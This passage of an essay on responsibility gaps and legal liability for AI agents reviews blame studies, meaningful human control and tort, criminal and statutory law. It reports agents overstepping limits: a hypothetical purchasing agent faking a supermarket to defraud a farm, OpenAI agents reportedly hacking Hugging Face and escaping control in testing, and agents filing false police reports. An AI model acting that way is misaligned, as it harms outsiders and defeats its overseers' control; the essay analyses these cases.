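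Experiments provide some evidence about where people direct this desire. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, people mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation. If so, the human supervisor may become a moral crumple zone even when everybody knows the machine also failed.

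Later experiments found that people can be harsher on machines than on humans. In four experiments reported in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022), 1,045 people read about crashes that either the human or the automation had caused. They judged the automation and its creators more harshly than a human who had caused an equivalent crash. *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) also found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, regardless of whether the situation would have been harder for the car or the driver.

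These results may be compatible, because people may expect a human driver to correct the machine's mistakes but not the reverse. If so, a human who fails to step in has broken an obligation as well as made an error, and such obligations matter in the Path Model of Blame. These experiments did not show that this is the reason.

People also blame machines they do not regard as moral agents. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) found that people blamed AI systems about as much as humans for the same bail decisions, but assigned humans more of the forward-looking kinds of responsibility, such as a duty to ensure that things go well. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,559 people and found that many wanted to punish automated systems, although they did not think doing so would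 deter harm or achieve retribution.

Danaher therefore seems right that the desire to punish persists without a suitable target. But the participants in these studies read short stories about strangers, and in the crash experiments the researchers told them who had made the mistake. In real cases, investigators often spend months finding that out, and people may blame differently while they wait. The desire to punish a machine or its supervisor is also not evidence that either deserves punishment.

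### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the debate has focused on blame and neglected other things people owe each other.

| Gap | What is missing | Example from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | A road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
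| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers who consider only a system's technical benefits |

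The last three gaps can exist even when someone is clearly to blame, and all four can occur without a learning machine. A bank that refused a loan because of a SCHUFA score usually could not explain the score, which is a gap in moral accountability. Arkansas had a gap in public accountability when its officials could not explain the errors in people's home-care hours, although a court might well have found someone negligent. PocketOS apparently did not know what the token its agent found could do, which is at least close to a gap in active responsibility.

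Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also trace culpability gaps to the *problem of many hands*, which is older than AI. An automated car may depend on its driver, its manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers, a standards agency and a licensing authority. Each party may have a legitimate excuse for a crash that the group could have prevented. This can also happen inside one company. At Boeing, different employees knew different things about MCAS. Machine learning makes the problem worse because its results are harder to predict and explain.

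They criticise "fatalists" such as Matthias and Sparrow for treating the gap as insoluble, and "deflationists" for dismissing it. They also warn against "solutionists", who expect a single technical or legal reform to close it. If a program explained its diagnoses, for example, the doctor could answer her patient's questions, but this would not motivate an engineer to look for dangers. Compensation would help a victim without telling her why she was hurt. The scheme is useful because it shows which remedy addresses which problem. Its breadth is also a weakness, since the last three gaps describe duties that somebody has and is failing to meet. These failures are serious, but they do not support Matthias's claim that some harms are beyond everyone's responsibility.

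### Meaningful human control

The remedy that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer is *meaningful human control*, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, gave the idea a philosophical foundation. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain its two conditions, which apply to the people and the machine together:

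- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have.

They compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury changes with the temperature but not with the humidity. Similarly, someone who changes jobs only for a higher salary tracks money and not how rewarding the work is. Neither condition requires a human to approve each action. A driverless car that slows down for children may track the right reasons, and a weapon may fail to track them even if a bored operator presses a button each time it fires.

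Suppose an AI agent at a welfare office proposes to stop payments to people who appear to have broken the rules. A supervisor must approve each proposal, and 300 arrive every hour, so she has 12 seconds for each. Checking a file properly takes two minutes, so she could check 30 an hour, or 10%, and approve the rest unread. If 1% of the proposals are wrong, there are 24 errors in an eight-hour day, and she would catch two or three. About 22 people would wrongly lose their payments each day, with her approval on record.

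Whether the office meets the tracking condition depends on how it handles reasons such as illness. Say a man missed an appointment because he was in hospital. If the agent ignores hospital stays and the supervisor has no time to look for them, the office does not respond to a reason that plainly matters, even though she approves the decision. By Douer and Meyer's measure, her contribution would be small. If the agent checks hospital records and leaves such payments unchanged, the office tracks that reason even when she approves everything without reading it.

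The office could satisfy the tracing condition without the supervisor. She may not know how the agent works, but the manager who bought it and set the pace may understand both the software and the consequences of a mistake. Responsibility then traces back to him. If the supervisor is the only person who understands the system at all, she formally meets the condition, even though she can do little with what she knows. The two conditions alone do not capture this problem well, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The supervisor shares the blame if she can slow the queue without penalty and chooses not to, but most of it belongs to whoever set the quota if she would lose her job for slowing it.

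In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) warns that people who supervise swarms of rescue drones may similarly keep formal responsibility after losing any practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that people make the decision earlier, when they have time to think. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would similarly set an autonomous weapon's limits before using it, after working through its behaviour in simulations that slow down events normally too fast for people to follow. The welfare manager could likewise bar the agent from stopping payments to anyone in hospital and limit the supervisor's reviews to the 20 most doubtful cases an hour. The supervisor would then have three minutes per case, enough to check it properly.

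Limits set in advance cover only situations that somebody thought of. If a flood closes the post office and the agent cuts off everyone who failed to return a form, Matthias's problem reappears on a smaller scale. The manager may be blameless on the first morning if he could not reasonably have expected this, but he loses that excuse if he leaves the agent running after the complaints arrive.

Calderonio (2025) finds in *The Start Button Problem* that no proposed solution to the moral gap has won consensus, and objects that keeping control over a machine's operations may sacrifice the benefits of automating them. The welfare office faces this trade-off. If the supervisor checked all 300 proposals properly, an hour's work would take her ten hours. The office would have to hire nine more people like her, slow the agent down, or decide which errors it is willing to answer for.

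## How the law assigns liability

When someone harmed by an AI system sues, the court must either order somebody to pay or leave the victim with the loss, whether or not anyone deserves blame. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) explains that the system cannot pay because the law treats it as an object. The victim therefore needs a legal theory that connects a person or company to what the system did.

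### A fraud that nobody asked for

Suppose a restaurant chain buys an AI purchasing agent from a software company and tells it to cut the price of tomatoes. The agent opens an email account in the name of a supermarket that doesn't exist, orders $90,000 worth of tomatoes from a farm and cancels on the morning of delivery. It then offers to buy a third of the tomatoes for the chain at half price. The farm accepts the $15,000, and the rest rot.

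The farm has lost $75,000. A court might make the chain hand over the $15,000 it saved, but the other $60,000 is gone. The obvious claim is fraud, which would require the farm to prove that somebody knew the order was false or didn't care whether it was true. No person at either company knew there was an order.

*Negligence* doesn't require knowledge of the harm. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a victim in the UK must show that the defendant breached a duty of care owed to them and that the breach caused them a loss. The chain could have confined the agent to its own email account. The software company could have tested whether the agent lied to suppliers when told to save money. If both were careless, a court could divide liability for the loss between them, much as the jury did with the driver and the manufacturer in Benavides v. Tesla.

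Both companies would reply that they could not have foreseen a fake supermarket. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes this as the main obstacle to suing users, since an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction. But courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. The farm would only need to show that a careful company would have expected the agent to deceive trading partners, which gets easier as such behaviour becomes better known. A separate difficulty is that many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

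To recover its loss from the software company under *strict product liability*, the farm would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the loss, but not that anybody was careless. In practice the difference from negligence can be small, because American courts often call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The farm would again be arguing about what the company could have foreseen and done.

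An American court might not treat the agent as a product. *Operational Agency* describes a case against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, in which the court let a product claim proceed because it concerned the chatbot's design, not the content of its messages. According to the paper, this reasoning probably won't extend to purely functional agents, which lack the humanlike features at issue in that case. Product liability also mainly covers injuries and property damage. The tomatoes rotted because nobody bought them, so the farm's loss is probably financial.

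The farm would do best if the agent had been a human clerk. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The farm would have to prove only the clerk's fraud and its connection to the job, and the chain would pay the full $75,000.

This rule transfers liability from one legal person to another, and an AI agent is not a legal person. *Operational Agency* points out that an AI agent, despite its name, cannot enter a legal agency relationship, which requires consent and a shared understanding. A court could extend the rule by analogy, as the legal scholar Anat Lior proposed in 2020. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the test for employment is whether the hiring party controls how the work is done as well as the result. The analogy therefore fits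 less well the more autonomy an agent has. The chain set a price target and left the method to the agent, so the agent looks more like an outside contractor.

| Theory | What the farm must prove | Who pays | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused a foreseeable loss | Whichever company was careless, or both | The companies say nobody could have expected this; the loss is financial |
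| Product liability | A defect in the software that caused the loss | The software company | Software may not be a product; the loss is financial |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong that the agent committed as part of its job | The restaurant chain | The agent is not a person who can commit a legal wrong |

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes a more optimistic view of existing law. It argues that ordinary product liability rules are enough when harm comes from flawed design, programming or instructions, and that negligence law covers careless users. But it concedes that a victim may struggle to show whether the cause was a coding choice, poor training data or an unforeseeable interaction between parts of the system. In one case it cites, a motorcyclist sued General Motors after a self-driving test car hit him, and the two sides disputed how much the human safety driver had contributed to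 the collision.

### Why criminal law is harder

If the clerk had invented the supermarket, prosecutors could charge him with fraud. If the manager had told the agent to invent it, they could charge her, because she would have used the agent as a tool. In the actual case they could probably charge no one, because fraud requires an intention to deceive and the manager intended only to buy cheaper tomatoes.

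Computer intrusion raises the same problem. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences require only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face deliberately, in the behavioural sense described earlier, but apparently no person at OpenAI intended them to. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

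Criminal negligence fills part of this gap, but mainly where someone is hurt. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the British standard requires a disregard for others' lives and safety that is serious enough to count as criminal. It might cover a hospital that let an untested agent run a morphine pump, but it would not cover a chain whose agent cheated a farm.

What people know can also change while the agent is running. Suppose the farm complains, and the manager reads the emails but leaves the agent's settings alone because the agent is saving money. If it then cheats a second farm, she can no longer claim she didn't know. Proving that she intended the second fraud would still be harder than if she had written the emails herself.

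Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to close the gap for hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes its two main rules, which carry both criminal and civil penalties:

- An agent's *operator* is liable if they know that it will recklessly cause hacking damage.
- An agent's *developer* is liable if they knew or should have known that it could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

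The rule for developers would add a standard close to negligence to a statute based on intention. Leading developers routinely test their models' hacking skills, so they could hardly deny knowing about those skills, and most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Murphy says that executives could go to prison. The bill would not help the farm, because the purchasing agent lied but did not hack anything.

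In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) also worry that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal for a human. They propose designing agents to obey the law. A purchasing agent built this way would refuse to impersonate a supermarket, even if that were the cheapest way to buy tomatoes. Somebody would still have to pay for the harm caused when such an agent failed.

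### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should judge the people behind an AI program by *objective standards* instead of looking for intent in the program. These standards compare a defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would do, whatever the defendant was thinking. Ayres and Balkin say that the AI programs of their time do not have intentions in the way that humans do, so if liability depended on intention, anyone could escape it by using a program.

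The law already has two ways to assign liability without proving what someone intended. It sometimes *ascribes* an intention, as when it treats a person who knew that an injury was substantially certain as if they had wanted it. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The law can also require reasonable behaviour regardless of intention, as negligence law does. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI acted reasonably. Where the law already demands more than reasonable behaviour, as with the special loyalty a financial adviser owes a client, a company that uses AI for the job would have to meet the same standard.

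They describe three ways a company could be liable: for what an AI does on its behalf, for training or supervising the AI carelessly, or for hosting a program that creates foreseeable risks to others. The farm could use the first two against the chain and the last two against the software company, if it runs the agent on its own servers.

Ayres and Balkin's best argument draws on the reasons for considering a person's state of mind in law. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that a person can be convicted for online threats only if they had some understanding that the messages were threatening. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear of breaking the law by mistake. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear, so they see no reason to extend that rule to the program or the company using it.

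Ayres and Balkin consider a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. American law protects journalists who write about public figures unless they knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, but it makes no sense to ask what a chatbot knew. Ayres and Balkin compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product, and would ask whether its designers tested it, filtered its output and warned users. The ordinary rules would apply to a user who publishes the false accusation, because the user is a human with intentions, and the user would have a duty to take reasonable steps to check it.

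The proposal works less well for the farm. Fraud requires knowledge, so the chain would be liable only if it had acted unreasonably. If a human clerk had committed the fraud, the chain would have to pay however careful it had been. Replacing the clerk with an agent would therefore reduce the chain's liability, although Ayres and Balkin say that people should not get a lower duty of care by substituting an agent for a human. They could avoid this by ascribing the fraud to the agent and holding the chain liable as an employer would be. They say the objective standard might be negligence or strict liability, but don't give a general rule for choosing between them.

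Criminal cases raise a more serious objection. Ayres and Balkin work through only defamation and copyright, where the usual penalty is money. If a prosecutor used an objective standard to imprison an engineer whose agent hacked a hospital, the argument about liberty would apply again, because the engineer has liberty to lose and might abandon useful work to avoid the risk. This is a reason to treat civil and criminal liability differently, and it also applies to the Hawley-Murphy bill.

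Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law should sometimes treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. They cite experiments in which agents persist in goals and form their own strategies, and they propose a list of factors for deciding when conduct qualifies. A court could then call the fake order intentional because the agent planned it in several steps, and decide separately which company must answer for it. That would supply the intent missing from the farm's fraud claim, but the court would have to examine how the agent worked, which costs far more than asking whether the companies in the chain had been careful.

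### Blaming the machine

A company might argue that its AI is responsible for a harm, not the company itself. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required customers to request the discount before the flight, and it refused to pay. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, the airline said that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. The tribunal also understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

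In 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees, according to a BBC report quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was an easy case because the airline had put the chatbot there to answer customers, and the wrong answer was a foreseeable mistake. The tribunal needed only to find that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The farm, by contrast, had never dealt with the chain until after the fraud.

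The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Defendants may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may show that somebody else was partly at fault.

These exceptions answered an objection from the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which had feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Both groups dropped their opposition after the Senate amended the bill, and the legislature passed it unanimously, according to *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors.

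AB 316 therefore changes less than it may seem to. The Senate committee had found no case in which the defence had succeeded, and noted that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. In California, the restaurant chain could not argue that the agent did this rather than the company, but it could use much the same facts to argue that nobody could have expected the agent to do it. The statute probably matters most for causation. Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant because another person's deliberate act came between the carelessness and the harm, as when a thief uses a gun that its owner failed to lock away. AB 316 stops a company from arguing that its own AI's action was such an intervening act.

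The Children's Advocacy Institute compares California's AB 316 to a lawsuit over a dog bite, in which a negligent owner cannot blame the dog. The comparison suggests a stricter rule than AB 316, which does not make AI companies liable without fault. By contrast, California dog owners generally have to pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten before and they had no reason to expect it.

### The European directives

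The European Union has moved further towards strict liability, but only for some victims. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly covers software and AI systems and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a producer is also liable for defects that develop after the sale as the system learns. If the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court will presume the product was defective, which helps victims who cannot inspect a model themselves.

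The directive would still not help the farm, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not businesses for lost income. If the agent had instead bought contaminated tomatoes after ignoring a failed safety test, a diner who fell ill could sue the software company without proving carelessness. She would still have to show that the software was defective and had caused her illness. The company could then try to prove that the defect was undiscoverable given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. When a machine behaves in ways its makers did not expect, this defence could bring back much of the argument about foreseeability.

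A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault. The European Commission proposed in 2022 that courts should sometimes presume that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal. A European farm would therefore have to rely on its country's law of negligence or fraud and whatever evidence it could obtain.

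### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a *public nuisance*, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to hack Hugging Face. The state is challenging how the company ran its tests and what it told the public about them.

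The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed the safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with known flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the state can prove these allegations, the earlier escapes will be its best evidence, because they gave OpenAI reason to expect another.

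OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This is a public statement, not a legal defence, and it doesn't blame the agents. It may help the state, since a problem that every laboratory has identified is foreseeable. A common practice can also be careless. *Operational Agency* compares AI developers' situation to a tugboat case in which few operators carried working radios to receive storm warnings, but the court still held that the tugs should have had them.

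Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The examples in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) include an agent that gained access to an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, and $5 billion if it instead counted each of a million misled customers. The penalties would go to the state, and Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

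### Strict liability as autonomy rises

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," Stanciuc reports. But existing law may not make them liable. Hawley called for new rules at a Senate hearing that month, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Florida's suit against OpenAI shows how unsettled the law is. Its claims include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

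Several proposals would go beyond negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would let people bring product liability claims against developers in federal court. Companies that use an AI system would be liable mainly for misusing or modifying it, and could ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would not require victims to prove a defect, but it would apply only to developers of the most advanced models and only to catastrophic harm.

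Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Suppose 500 chains use the purchasing agent from the tomato fraud, and it causes one $75,000 fraud a year among all of them. The only way to prevent the fraud is to have people review every email, which would cost $200,000 in total. Under the P × L > B test, skipping the review is not negligent, because the review would cost more than the loss it prevented. A different supplier would lose $75,000 each year, and nobody would have to compensate it.

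Under strict liability, the software company would pay the $75,000 and could recover it by charging each customer $150 more. The company still wouldn't pay for the review, but its price would now include the cost of the harm, so chains that gained less than $150 from the agent would stop using it. The company would also profit from finding a cheaper safeguard, even if no court had required it. This argument for strict liability becomes stronger as autonomy rises, because fewer people can prevent each harm and more harm occurs despite reasonable care.

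Opponents worry that strict liability would discourage machines that are safer than people. In the earlier example of a city's traffic, human drivers injure 100 people a year, 90 of them carelessly, and driverless cars would injure 20. Human drivers are liable for 90 injuries under negligence, and the driverless company would be liable for only 20 under strict liability. But if its cars injured 95 people, the company would be liable for all 95 and would pay more in damages than human drivers do, even though its cars were slightly safer. The objection is therefore sound only for modest improvements in safety.

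Strict liability for developers may also make users careless. If the software company always pays, the chain has less reason to keep the agent out of other email accounts or to set a realistic price target. Reducing the developer's share when the user was careless would help, as would placing strict liability on whichever company decided to run the agent without supervision. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act similarly makes a company, not the user, responsible for how a self-driving car drives.

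Strict liability also cannot deter a company from risking more damage than it can pay for. A developer worth $10 billion loses at most $10 billion, whether its model causes $20 billion of damage or $2 trillion. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers catastrophes this large, so it would probably need compulsory insurance or direct safety rules to work well.

Finally, there has to be someone to sue. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI systems to the animals of medieval English law. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian and a driverless car is like a pit bull, and each has an owner who can pay for the harm it does. An openly available model that thousands of people have copied and altered is more like a fox, which nobody owns but which does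 limited damage. A network of agents that earns its own money and makes more agents after its creators have lost control is like a wolf, the dangerous case. Medieval communities killed wolves rather than trying to make anyone pay for the damage.
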